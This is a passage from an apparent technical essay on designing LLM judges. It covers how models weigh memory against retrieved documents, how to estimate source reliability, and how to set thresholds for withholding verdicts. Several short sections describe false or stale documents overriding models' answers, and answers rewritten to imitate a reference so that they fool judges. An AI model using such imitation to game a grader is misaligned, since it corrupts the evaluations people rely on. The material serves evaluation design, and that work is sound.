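So far, judges have seemed to rely too much on their memory, but research on models that answer questions often finds the opposite. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) gave six models 1,294 questions on drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places, each with a document that contained the answer. They then altered the answer, sometimes slightly and sometimes absurdly, making numbers up to ten times too large or too small and changing a name like Bob Green to Rob Greene or Blob Lawnface.

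When GPT-4o had answered correctly from memory and was then given a document containing a false answer, it adopted the false answer 60.8% of the time. GPT-3.5 did so 62.6% of the time and Claude Opus 31.3%. The models were less likely to adopt an error the further it was from the truth, and less likely to abandon an answer to which they had assigned a high probability. In the domain where this second relationship was steepest, a ten-point rise in the probability a model assigned to its own answer was associated with a 4.5-point fall in how often it followed the document.

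ClashEval also tested the reverse case, where the document was right and the model's memory was wrong. GPT-4o followed the document 90.3% of the time and kept its own wrong answer 4.1% of the time. A test needs this case because a model that ignored every document would get a perfect score if all the documents were false.

All of these models are now out of date, but GPT-4o allows a useful comparison because both experiments tested it. As a judge, it failed 57% to 86% of the answers that matched a random substitute across the four datasets, yet as an answerer it accepted most of the false documents. The results are much closer when the errors are comparable. With plausible substitutes, GPT-4o as a judge passed 60.5% to 79.9% of the answers that matched the reference, depending on the dataset. This is close to its 60.8% acceptance rate in ClashEval, which mixed mild errors with extreme ones.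 The comparison is rough because ClashEval's figure covers only questions that GPT-4o could answer from memory, but it suggests that the same model can follow its memory or the evidence depending largely on how believable the false statement is.

### How the evidence is presented

Researchers studied conflicts between a model's memory and the evidence before automated judges existed. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) replaced names in passages. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917 instead of Germany. They tested T5, a language model that predates today's chatbots, after training it to answer questions from passages. It still gave the original answer up to 20% of the time when trained on one dataset and up to 75% when trained on another. Larger versions relied on memory more.

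Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that the edited passages were unconvincing. A passage that calls London the capital of the USA and then mentions the Washington Monument still points to Washington. When they swapped names in this way, ChatGPT and GPT-4 mostly kept to their memory. When they had ChatGPT write a fluent passage for the false answer from scratch, the models mostly accepted it. One such passage made Néma, a town in Mauritania, the capital of the Kingdom of France and gave it a royal palace. Given two such passages and none supporting the remembered answer, ChatGPT chose its remembered answer over the false one only 3.7% of the time and GPT-4 8.9%.

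These models are long superseded, but newer results for fluent passages are similar. Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 open models, including the Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families. Replacing a single false sentence with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens (word fragments) made the false answer more likely in every model, by 1 to 57 percentage points.

A reference answer is about the weakest form of evidence, because it is a bare name or number with no supporting detail to make an absurd answer seem plausible. That may be one reason judges resist false references more than answerers resist false documents. If so, a judge that rejects a false reference answer could still accept the same error in a well-written page.

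The number of passages on each side also affects the model's choice. When Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4 one passage supporting its remembered answer and one against, it chose the remembered answer 65.4% of the time. With one passage for and two against, it still did so 50.3% of the time, so it gave extra weight to the passage that agreed with its memory. The order of the passages hardly affected GPT-4, but Llama2-7B's preference for its memory ranged from 33.3% to 82.8% depending on which passage came first.

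ClashEval found that extra documents can protect a model from a false one, even when they aren't chosen to contradict it. When Wu and colleagues added four other retrieved documents, GPT-4o adopted false answers 38.3% of the time, down from 58.2%. (The 58.2% differs slightly from the figure given earlier because it comes from a separate run.) But extra documents also reduce the influence of correct ones. Claude Opus followed a correct document 90.1% of the time when it was the only document and 77.8% when it was one of five.

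Most of these experiments used false documents, whereas a judge that searches will often find true ones. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024) took questions that models had answered wrongly from memory and gave them real passages containing the right answer. Across six datasets, the three models in the main results kept the wrong remembered answer in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases, which fits the encouraging result from Lee and colleagues' control. However, Llama2-7B and Mixtral-8x7B still found the right answer only about 77% of the time on average, and most of their errors were new wrong answers rather than remembered ones.

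Models were more likely to keep the wrong answer when it also appeared in the passage. This is a problem for questions about who holds an office, because an article reporting that Baker has taken over will usually mention Alvarez, the previous officeholder. These were small models from 2023, so the rates are of limited use now, but a test set should still include pages that name both people.

### Memory, instructions and the order of the conversation

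In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) argues that the earlier studies disagree because they put models in three different situations. If a model sees one document and nothing has prompted its own answer, its response depends on the quality of the document. If the model's own answer and the document are both explicitly present, the response depends on how well the model knows the fact. If the instructions specify which source to use, the instructions matter most.

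The supporting experiments tested five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on 450 PopQA questions. Each model saw a one-sentence false document. When the document came first, Claude followed it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the model had already answered the question in an earlier turn, these rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. How well known the subject was now made a difference, with GPT-5.5 following the document on 94.6% of the most obscure third of questions and 71.0% of the best-known third. Merely telling GPT-5.5 that it had already given a certain answer had almost no effect.

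Instructions had the largest effect. When told to use only the document, all five models followed the false document almost every time on 100 of the questions. When told to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 followed it 6.1% of the time, Claude 7.6%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 11.8%, Llama 4 Maverick 50.6% and DeepSeek V3 70.8%. Sun and colleagues' comparison of tasks is consistent with this, although their models switched less easily between the document and their own knowledge.

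The framework is useful but doesn't fully account for judges. A grading prompt specifies which source to use, so the judge should nearly always follow the reference. GPT-5 did, but GPT-4o didn't, even with the explicit instruction. Following the supplied source may be harder when grading than when answering. The difference could instead be that newer models follow instructions better, but DeepSeek V3 is far from new and followed the document reliably. Jeripity Venkata's own experiments didn't vary document quality, so the claim about it is borrowed from Longpre and colleagues and from Xie and colleagues.

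Strength of memory has the most support across these studies, but there are exceptions. Jeripity Venkata found that each roughly 2.7-fold increase in page views (one unit of log-popularity) cut the odds of following the document by 31% to 40% once the model had committed to an answer. Fouilhé and colleagues found that 17 of their 31 models relied more on memory for countries with frequently used names, but found no such effect in Qwen3-14B or Qwen3-32B. Perhaps training on enough text gives models strong memories of even the obscure cases.

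Two studies found opposite effects when the false answer was a famous name. Lee and colleagues' judges were less likely to accept famous substitutes than obscure ones, while Longpre and colleagues found that T5 was more likely to adopt them, at least on questions close to its training data. One possible explanation, which neither study tests, is that T5 had to produce the name itself, which is easier when the name is familiar, whereas a judge only has to decide whether the name is acceptable.

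### Looking inside the model

If a few components of a model determined whether it followed its memory or the evidence, a designer might be able to adjust them instead of relying on prompts. The natural candidates are attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information from one position in a text to another. Jeripity Venkata cites 2024 work in which Jin and colleagues identified "memory heads", which mainly help to recall facts from training, and "context heads", which mainly carry information from the prompt, though a single head could do some of both.

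Later work makes this look less promising. According to Fouilhé and colleagues, the study that introduced the ParaConflict dataset found that the two kinds of head can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly. It also found that the effects of adjusting several heads don't simply add up. Turning down a "memory head" might therefore make a judge follow references on one set of questions and its memory on another.

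Fouilhé and colleagues measured which answer the model favored at each layer. In every model family, the remembered answer and the one in the prompt separated clearly only in the second half of the network. This shows where the model decides between them but doesn't yet offer a way to control the decision.

Their other results suggest that whether a judge favors its memory or the evidence may depend on the prompt as well as the model. Changing a plain question to "Of course, the capital of ... is" shifted Qwen3-14B's reliance on memory by as much as 95 percentage points. In an older model, Pythia-2.8B, placing 128 tokens of text about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of answers that followed the statement from 29% to 93%. The same filler had the opposite effect in some Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models.

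### Adapting the test to a judge that searches

The swapped-reference test is nearly enough for a judge that only compares answers with references. The designer should run it with the judge's exact prompt, and again whenever the prompt or model changes. Step 1 has to happen in a separate conversation, because a judge that has just answered "Alvarez" is less likely to follow a reference that gives a different name. Grading prompts that ask the judge to solve the problem before it reads the reference have the same effect. They may be sensible when the judge is supposed to grade for truth, but not when it is supposed to follow the reference.

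A judge that reads documents needs to be tested with the false answer in more than one form, such as a bare reference, a real page with a single name changed, and a fluent page written around the false answer. If the judge rejects the false answer only in the first two forms, its success depends on the evidence being clumsy.

If the standard is support by the documents, the judge should follow all of these pages, and the gap's meaning doesn't change. If the standard is truth, following false pages is a failure, and the designer needs ClashEval's two figures instead: how often the judge gives up a correct belief for a false page, and how often it keeps a wrong belief despite a true page. Reducing one tends to increase the other. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o choose between its answers with and without the document based on its relative confidence in each. Accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%,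 but the model ignored correct documents about four times as often.

Training can further increase a model's reliance on the evidence. Longpre and colleagues added passages with swapped names to T5's training data. On training questions paired with such passages, the model's tendency to give remembered answers fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. Its accuracy on unaltered questions from another dataset rose by about four points. Lee and colleagues propose similar training for judges. This would suit a judge that grades against references, but a judge that checks whether claims are true would presumably also learn to accept mistaken and planted pages.

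Finally, a judge can follow the reference too closely. In *Curse of Knowledge*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite the weaker answer in each of 1,056 pairs so that it resembled the reference or the marking instructions without becoming better. A correct reference raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy by 4.7 points on the original pairs but lowered it by 1.7 points on pairs with a rewritten answer. In mathematics, imitating the reference's format, with phrases such as "therefore" and "let x be", was the most effective way to distract judges from an error they had previously located.

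Li and colleagues report that reasoning models were usually more accurate but more easily fooled by this kind of imitation. Lee and colleagues found that reasoning models were better at following references. The two results are compatible, since a judge that relies more on the reference is easier to fool with an answer that merely looks like it. The models in both studies are old, but adding some imitations to the test set takes little work, and training would reward a generator that happened to produce them.

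## Weigh the judge's memory against sources of different reliability

A judge whose standard is truth needs a way to weigh its memory against its documents. Sources often disagree, and Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) found in *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* that about a quarter of the unambiguous factual questions they put to Google returned pages with different answers. The people they asked to choose between the answers mostly went with the majority. Fewer relied on a trusted source or their own memory, and fewer still on the date.

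A more careful method is to treat the judge's memory as one more source that may be wrong and combine it with the others using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

### The odds calculation

Suppose the head of the company can only be Alvarez or Baker. The odds for Baker are the probability that Baker is the head divided by the probability that Alvarez is. When the judge reads a page naming Baker, Bayes' rule revises the odds like this:

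*new odds = old odds × (chance of this page if Baker is the head) / (chance of this page if Alvarez is the head)*

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. Let *r* be the source's reliability, the probability that its statement on this kind of matter is correct. The page names Baker with probability *r* if Baker is the head and 1 − *r* if Alvarez is, so the likelihood ratio is *r*/(1 − *r*). A source of reliability 0.8 multiplies the odds by 4, and one of reliability 0.5 leaves them unchanged. A page naming Alvarez divides the odds by the same ratio. If the sources make their mistakes independently, the judge can multiply or divide the odds by each source's ratio in turn.

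Suppose the judge is 90% sure of Alvarez, so the odds for Baker are 1 to 9. It then finds pages from sources of reliability 0.8 that name Baker.

| Starting odds for Baker | Evidence | Final odds | Probability of Baker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | One page | 4 to 9 | 0.31 |
| 1 to 9 | Two independent pages | 16 to 9 | 0.64 |
| 1 to 9 | Two pages, the second copied from the first | 4 to 9 | 0.31 |
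| 1 to 1, because such posts often change hands | Two independent pages | 16 to 1 | 0.94 |

The text of the pages could be identical across the last three rows. If the judge passes any answer that is more likely than not to be correct, "Baker" passes when the two pages are independent and fails when one is a copy. A judge that treats copies as independent reports will reward answers just because many sites repeat them.

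A single reliability figure can be too crude for facts that change. Neglected web pages keep naming the former head for years, but few pages name a new head when there isn't one. Suppose that pages of a certain kind still name the old head 40% of the time after a change, and wrongly name a new one 2% of the time when nothing has changed. A page naming Baker then multiplies the odds that the head has changed by 30 (0.60/0.02), while a page naming Alvarez divides them by only 2.45 (0.98/0.40). One page naming Baker would therefore outweigh three naming Alvarez.

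### How far to trust the judge's memory

The starting odds should reflect how often the judge is right at a given level of confidence. A designer can measure this by asking the judge questions with known answers, without giving it documents, and counting how often it is right at each level.

A judge's confident memories can be wrong more often than its confidence suggests. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) had seven models judge claims from memory several times. DeepSeek-v3 gave the same verdict every time on about 93% of the claims, but their figures imply that only 65% of those unanimous verdicts were right, compared with 89% for Qwen3-32B. Claims that fact-checkers take up are probably harder than most, and newer models may be better calibrated. Still, if a judge's firmest memories are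 right 65% of the time, the odds for Baker should start at 7 to 13, and a single page of reliability 0.8 raises the probability to 0.68.

DeepSeek-v3 gave its own memory more weight than this. When given accurate evidence, it corrected 67% of its wrong verdicts where its repeated answers had disagreed, but only 41% where they had all agreed.

The judge should also discount its memory for age. If the memory was right with probability *c* at the training cutoff, and a share *h* of such posts gets a new holder each year, it is still right after *t* years with probability *c*(1 − *h*)^*t*. With *c* = 0.9, *h* = 0.25 and *t* = 2, that comes to 0.51, or roughly the even odds in the last row of the table. For a fact that can't change, such as the year the company was founded, *h* is zero and there is no discount.

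The discount should probably start somewhat before the official cutoff. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, tested twelve models on medical recommendations that authorities had later reversed. All twelve were nearly perfect on long-settled reversals, but on recent ones GPT-4o's accuracy was 76% and Claude Opus 4.5's was 87%. Even when a model has learned the newer fact, it may not use it. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) selected facts that four small open models could update correctly when the prompt mentioned the date, and found that the models still preferred the older version in 4% to 10% of cases.

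### When the page is older than the memory

Retrieved pages can also be out of date, and the judge's memory may be more recent. Ahmed and colleagues collected 317 changes in medicine, law, software and platform rules, and gave models a real document from before each change. These outdated documents overturned 30% of one Llama model's correct answers and 37% of one Qwen model's. When the prompt told the models to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. In a separate test, a single outdated document overturned 74 of GPT-5.5's 83 correct medical answers.

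Putting dates in the prompt barely changed the models' answers. The experimenters tested this on 50 of the changes by keeping the document the same and moving only the date of the question, so that the document was still valid in one version and superseded in the other. But when the prompt also stated when the old guidance had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases and Llama-3.1-70B in at least 47.

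A designer should therefore have the system work out whether each page still applies and give the judge the result. This resolves many apparent conflicts. If Baker replaced Alvarez in March, a January page naming Alvarez and an April page naming Baker were both correct when written, and the January page is not evidence against Baker. Few pages include the date they stopped being true, so the system often has to infer it from a later page.

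### Estimating reliability without an answer key

Checking a sample of a source's past statements is one way to estimate its reliability, but that takes a lot of work, and many sources have no checked record. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) describes an alternative, a statistical method for estimating the error rates of people compiling patient records when nobody knows the true answers.

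Toloka's *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene*, the documentation for a modern software version, describes the method's two steps. The method uses provisional error rates to estimate the probability of each possible answer, then uses those probabilities to re-estimate each observer's error rates. It repeats these steps until the estimates settle. Each observer has a separate error rate for each kind of mistake, so the method could represent a website that is slow to report changes but rarely reports changes that didn't happen.

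Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, apply a simpler version of this idea to retrieved documents. Their system, RA-RAG, works as follows:

1. Take a set of factual questions (200 in the main experiments) and have a language model answer each one from each source's documents separately.
2. Replace any answer that the documents don't support with "I don't know", and group answers that mean the same thing.
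3. Give every source a weight of 1. For each question, add up the weights behind each answer and provisionally accept the answer with the highest total.
4. Estimate each source's reliability *w* as the share of its answers that match the accepted ones, ignoring "I don't know".
5. Change each source's weight to *Nw* − 1, where *N* is the number of sources. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the weights stop changing.
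6. For a new question, go through the sources from most to least reliable until four have given an answer, and take a weighted vote.

In one of their examples, the question is when season 8 of the television series *Shameless* came back. Of six sources, three had no answer, two gave November 2018 and one gave November 2017, which was correct. A plain majority vote picks the wrong date. The two wrong sources had estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32, which give them weights of 0.56 and 0.92. The correct source had an estimated reliability of 0.89, which gives it a weight of 4.34. That exceeds the wrong sources' combined weight of 1.48, so the weighted vote picks the correct date.

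The odds calculation is also a weighted vote, because taking logarithms turns its multiplications into additions and gives each source a weight of log(*r*/(1 − *r*)). RA-RAG's weights are a rougher substitute, since they pick a winner but don't give the probability that the winner is right, which a judge needs to recognise a close call.

For the hardest test, Hwang and colleagues simulated nine sources. Reliable sources were accurate 90% of the time and unreliable ones 10%, and each source had relevant information for 60% of the questions. The table shows the accuracy of Llama-2-7B on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

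| Unreliable sources | Ordinary retrieval | Plain majority vote | RA-RAG | Weighted vote with true reliabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | 0.560 | 0.744 | 0.738 | 0.750 |
| 3 of 9 | 0.408 | 0.686 | 0.715 | 0.718 |
| 5 of 9 | 0.287 | 0.554 | 0.670 | 0.667 |
| 7 of 9 | 0.168 | 0.312 | 0.552 | 0.555 |

With seven unreliable sources, RA-RAG scored 0.552, compared with 0.312 for plain majority voting, and did almost as well as a system that was given the true reliabilities. Results with Llama-3-8B were nearly the same.

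Agreement could identify the honest sources even though seven out of nine were mostly wrong, because each simulated source picked its falsehoods independently from nine wrong answers per question. On average, 1.5 sources gave the right answer and 3.9 gave a wrong one, but each false answer got only about 0.4 votes. If all the unreliable sources had repeated the same falsehood, it would have had nearly four votes against 1.5 for the right answer. The first round would then have accepted the falsehood, and the method would have rated the unreliable sources as reliable and the honest ones as unreliable. The results are good evidence that the method works when errors are independent, but they don't show how well it works when many sources share a misconception.

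RA-RAG also doesn't count the model's memory as a vote, because step 2 discards answers that the documents don't support. On TriviaQA, an easier set of trivia questions, Llama-2-7B scored 0.596 from memory alone, well above the 0.425 for plain voting when seven of the nine sources were unreliable. RA-RAG scored 0.701. Adding memory as a tenth source with its own weight might have raised that score further, but Hwang and colleagues didn't try it.

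They did test the estimation step on three real sources, two politicians and an X account that posts breaking news. Their estimated reliabilities were 0.18, 0.54 and 0.66, compared with 0.17, 0.61 and 0.74 from fact-checks. This is encouraging, although the system searched Google News for evidence and may have found reports of the fact-checks themselves. The politicians' figures also cover only claims that PolitiFact chose to check, so they would be too low for the politicians' ordinary statements.

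### Copies should count once

False reports spread easily from site to site. In *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues cite a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a second United Airlines bankruptcy that never happened. A judge should count ten sites repeating such a story as one source. If that source has a reliability of 0.8, it multiplies the odds that the story is true by 4, whereas treating the ten sites as independent would multiply them by about a million.

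Research on combining databases, known as truth discovery, took up this problem long before language models. In *Integrating Conflicting Data*, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009) jointly estimate which sources copy from others and which values are true. Shared mistakes are the most useful clue to copying, because accurate sources will agree on most things anyway, while two sources that make the same unusual error probably have a common origin.

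Language models don't make this correction by themselves. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, gave four models documents that opposed their initial answer to a yes-or-no question. Several paraphrases of one document changed the answer in 70% to 77% of cases, while different documents did so in 63% to 68%. (When an answer did change, it took slightly more paraphrases than different documents to change it.)

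Grouping the copies before the judge reads them is safer. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, showed four small models 160 words from one source, either as one record or as four. Splitting the text into four records raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points. Some of this increase came from the extra formatting, since the effect shrank to between 1 and 13 points when both versions had the same layout. Wrongly merging four separate sources into one record lowered the probability of the answer they supported by 9 to 32 points.

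Finding the groups is the difficult part. In the researchers' test, text-matching tools missed every group of rewritten copies. A tool that compares meanings found them all, but the examples were deliberately tidy. The researchers also prove that no method that uses only the text can work in every case, because the same words could come from independent reporting or from copying. Different document identifiers don't show that documents are independent either, as *GraphEcho* (2026) notes of scientific papers. A designer would need other clues, such as links, publication times and credits to a news agency.

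The judge's memory can also duplicate a retrieved source. If a page naming Alvarez appeared before the training cutoff, the judge may have learned the name from that page or from others like it. Treating the memory and the page as independent support for Alvarez would then count the same evidence twice.

### Do language models use source credibility?

Language models take a source's reliability into account to some extent. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open models on pairs of tables that disagreed about an invented person, place or product, so the models couldn't answer from memory. The models generally preferred government sources to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media accounts.

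Repetition alone reversed this ranking. All 13 models preferred the social media table to the government's when it appeared twice, credited to the same account. When the table appeared once, credited to two accounts, they still preferred the government's. The models were responding to the repeated text and hardly at all to the number of sources. Instructing them to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. Extra training combined with a prompt about credibility reduced the effect by up to 79% in the one small model that received the training.

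Telling models about their sources has helped only slightly with real claims. In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025) gathered 611 claims for which Google returned both supporting and refuting pages. They used publishers' ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news outlets, in three ways.

| Use of the ratings | Llama-3.1 | Qwen-2 | Mistral |
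|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| Remove low-rated sources | 71.5% | 78.4% | 77.7% |
| Rank paragraphs by relevance and rating | 67.8% | 75.6% | 75.1% |
| Describe the source beside each paragraph | 73.2% | 79.2% | 79.9% |

Describing the source raised accuracy by one or two points, removing low-rated sources had no effect, and ranking sources by rating lowered accuracy. Ge and colleagues suggest that ranking fails because the most credible source often lacks the relevant facts. Accuracy is a weak measure here, since 486 of the 611 claims were false and a model that always answered "no" would score 79.5%. But for Llama and Mistral, a measure that gives true and false claims equal weight also rose with descriptions and fell with ranking. All three models are old, and current ones may make better use of the descriptions.

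Given these results, it seems best to divide the work as RA-RAG does. The language model reads each source and reports what the source states, and an ordinary program groups the copies and does the arithmetic. Asking the judge to explain how it weighed the sources is a poor substitute, because in Naphade's tests Llama-3.1-70B correctly identified the document that had most influenced its answer on only 26% of questions.

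### Objections to weighting sources

Hwang and colleagues criticise earlier systems for relying on a source's reputation, which they consider weak evidence of whether a particular claim is true. Reputations can be mistaken too. Media Bias/Fact Check had flagged some misleading sources as unreliable, and Ge and colleagues' annotators considered about 70% of them trustworthy. Reliability also varies by subject. Schuster and colleagues cite a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, although institutions usually rank above individuals.

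These are good reasons to estimate reliability separately for each subject and to base it on checked statements where possible. A company's website is an excellent source on who runs the company but a poor one on whether its products are safe. The estimates should also be kept away from 0 and 1. If a source has been right three times out of three, setting *r* to 1 would make its likelihood ratio infinite, and no amount of other evidence could outweigh it. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record avoids this and gives an estimate of 4/5, or 0.8.

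A second worry is that sources may agree because they share an error, and estimating reliability from agreement then makes matters worse. Grouping copies helps with errors that spread by copying, but not with misconceptions that many people hold independently. The best protection is probably a small set of questions with known answers. Even a few dozen should reveal whether the method has rated the wrong sources as reliable, provided they cover the same subjects. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that specialised topics are difficult because few other sources exist to compare. They also warn that a good source can suddenly turn bad, for instance when somebody hacks an account, so the estimates need regular updating.

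The third objection, and the hardest to answer, is that a less reliable source will sometimes be right. If a source of reliability 0.6 contradicts two of reliability 0.9, the odds are 54 to 1 against it. But a former employee may know that Baker has already taken over while the business press still names Alvarez. In such cases the judge would always fail the correct answer, and the generator would learn to stop giving it. Schuster and colleagues point out that marginalised individuals can be more credible than institutions on some matters, and that no ranking of sources is right in every context.

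Using odds is at least more flexible than a fixed ranking. Four independent sources of reliability 0.7 outweigh one of 0.95, by about 30 to 19, and a source can be given more weight later if it proves right. Keeping low-rated pages in the evidence also does little harm, since Ge and colleagues got no better results by removing them. But when only one low-rated source is right, the calculation will give the wrong answer until better evidence turns up.

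Finally, the two-way calculation assumes that exactly one side is right. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) gives the example of a claim that face masks cause hypoxia (a lack of oxygen). The evidence refutes the claim for healthy people but makes an exception for patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. A panel of three judges still returned "refuted", with 96% confidence. On 150 claims that annotators had labelled as having conflicting evidence, four newer judges chose "supported" or "refuted" in 21% to 48% of cases, even though they were instructed not to. Source quality and dates can settle some conflicts, but not ones like these. They also can't settle a conflict between two pages that use "head" for different jobs. The question is badly worded and both pages are right, so weighing them against each other will only make the judge confident in one of two correct answers.

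## Decide when to search and when to withhold a verdict

Even after weighing its sources, a judge may have a probability too low to act on. In the earlier example, two independent pages raised the probability of Baker to 0.64, and a judge that passes answers at 0.64 will be wrong about one time in three. It can instead withhold its verdict and leave the answer to a stronger judge or a person.

Xu traces the standard rule for withholding to a 1957 paper by C. K. Chow on machines that read printed characters. Under Chow's rule, the machine gives no answer unless one of the possible answers is probable enough. How probable depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose a wrong verdict costs ten times as much as a withheld one. Giving a verdict that is right with probability *p* then has an expected cost of 10(1 − *p*), against 1 for withholding, so the judge should give the verdict only if *p* is at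 least 0.9. If a wrong verdict costs only twice as much, the threshold drops to 0.5 and "Baker" passes. (In training, the cost of withholding depends on the reward that a withheld verdict earns, which is a separate decision.)

### Set the threshold from labelled answers

Chow's rule works only if the probabilities are accurate, and a judge's stated confidence often isn't. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, studied judges that choose the better of two responses. On a chat benchmark, GPT-4-turbo's confidence differed from its actual rate of agreement with people by an average of 22 percentage points, mostly because it was overconfident. On a set of summaries, they accepted its verdicts whenever its confidence was at least 0.9, aiming for 90% agreement. The accepted verdicts reached that level in only 42% of 1,000 random splits of the data.

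Their own method sets the threshold using 500 comparisons with known human preferences. It starts with a very strict threshold and loosens it step by step, only as far as the error rate among accepted verdicts stays reliably within the limit. To measure confidence better, they also showed the judge a few past choices from each of several annotators in turn and averaged the resulting probabilities, which cut the 22-point gap to under 10. If a judge's confidence is too low, the comparison goes to a stronger judge, from Mistral-7B to GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4-turbo, and the system withholds its verdict if confidence is too low for all three. This method met the 90% target in 90.8% of the splits and gave a verdict on 55.7% of comparisons.

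The same idea works with newer models. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested JEV, a cheap commercial judge that returns a probability for each label and no text, and sent the cases where JEV was less confident to GPT-6. These made up 31% of the 1,610 pairs of answers. The combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the price.

Confidence was a much poorer guide when the judges checked free-form responses for false statements without a reference. JEV, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 were right only 53.5% to 56% of the time, yet they gave their verdicts an average probability of 0.91 to 0.96. A threshold set on one kind of question may therefore be useless on another. With about 100 labelled examples, choosing the threshold cautiously left about a 5% risk of losing more than two points of accuracy. Giving each kind of task its own threshold cut that risk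 to under 1%.

A stronger judge helps when the first one lacks skill, but it may not help when the facts have changed. If every judge in the chain finished training before March, the strongest one also learned the outdated answer, Alvarez, perhaps more firmly than the others. Agreement with human annotators doesn't establish that a judge is correct either, since most annotators may not have heard about Baker.

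### Search before withholding

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, have an unsure judge search before it gives up. Their system works in three steps:

1. The judge grades the answer as true or false from memory. If its uncertainty is below a first threshold, the verdict stands. The uncertainty comes from the probabilities that the model assigns to the words "True" and "False".
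2. Otherwise, the system puts the question into a web search engine, and the judge grades the answer again with the top three results in front of it. If its uncertainty is now below a second threshold, the new verdict stands.
3. Otherwise, the system withholds the verdict.

To set the thresholds, they ran the first two steps on 1,000 labeled answers for each benchmark. For every possible pair of thresholds, they counted the accepted verdicts, *m*, and the wrong ones among them, *w*. The observed error rate *w*/*m* might be low by luck, so they calculated a Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the highest true error rate at which *w* or fewer mistakes would occur at least 5% of the time. Among the pairs whose bound was within the chosen limit, they picked the one that accepted the most verdicts.

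The calculation is simplest when there are no mistakes. If the true error rate is *R*, the chance that *m* accepted verdicts are all correct is (1 − *R*)^*m*. With *m* = 59, this chance is 5% when *R* = 1 − 0.05^(1/59), or 0.0495, so 59 accepted verdicts with no errors give an upper bound on the error rate of just under 5%, at 95% confidence. With one error, the judge would need 93 accepted verdicts to get the bound below 5%.

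Badshah and colleagues tested four small judges with 4 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows how often the judges' verdicts on Qwen3-8B's answers were right, first from memory and then with search. The last column shows coverage on NQ-Open at a 20% error limit, without and then with the search step.

| Judge | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA | HotpotQA | Coverage on NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
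| Qwen3-4B | 68% to 79% | 52% to 71% | 47% to 84% | 54% to 69% | 1% to 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71% to 84% | 54% to 79% | 44% to 88% | 58% to 76% | 7% to 82% |
| Qwen3-14B | 78% to 86% | 61% to 77% | 65% to 88% | 67% to 78% | 14% to 81% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% to 82% | 63% to 78% | 68% to 88% | 68% to 78% | 22% to 83% |

Search improved accuracy in every case, and the smallest judge with search beat the 14-billion-parameter judge without it on all four benchmarks. Gains were smaller (3 to 16 points) when the answers came from the larger Llama-3.1-70B.

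The increase in coverage from 7% to 82% is less secure than it looks. The Clopper–Pearson bound is valid for one pair of thresholds chosen in advance, but the researchers searched through many pairs and kept the best. When they corrected for that search, coverage fell from 82% to 5% on NQ-Open and from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA. The correction is very conservative, and the average error rate on fresh answers stayed within the 20% limit without it, so the coverage they could properly guarantee probably lies between the corrected and uncorrected figures. The 20% limit is also generous. At 10%, the same judge covered only 2% of NQ-Open even before the correction.

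It is also unclear how much of the extra coverage came from the evidence. The researchers tested this by giving the judge the search prompt with the results left blank. On HotpotQA, coverage rose from 5% with memory alone to 57% with blank results and 74% with real ones. Most of the gain therefore appeared without any evidence, though the researchers credit the retrieved evidence for it. Evidence accounted for a larger share of the gain at stricter limits on TriviaQA, where coverage at a 10% limit rose from 28% with memory alone to 38% with blank results and 63% with real ones.

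Searching made the judge less certain on 14% of PopQA answers and 29% of HotpotQA answers, with the other two benchmarks in between, often because the results were only partly relevant or contradicted each other. Becoming less certain is reasonable in such cases, and the judge withholds its verdict if its uncertainty exceeds the second threshold.

Three months later, the researchers repeated the searches for TriviaQA and HotpotQA. Many of the pages had changed, but the old thresholds still kept the error rate within the limit, and coverage moved by no more than six points. This suggests that the thresholds still work when search results change. It is weaker evidence that they work when facts change, because the benchmarks date from 2017 and 2018 and the researchers kept the same labels.

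### A confident judge never searches

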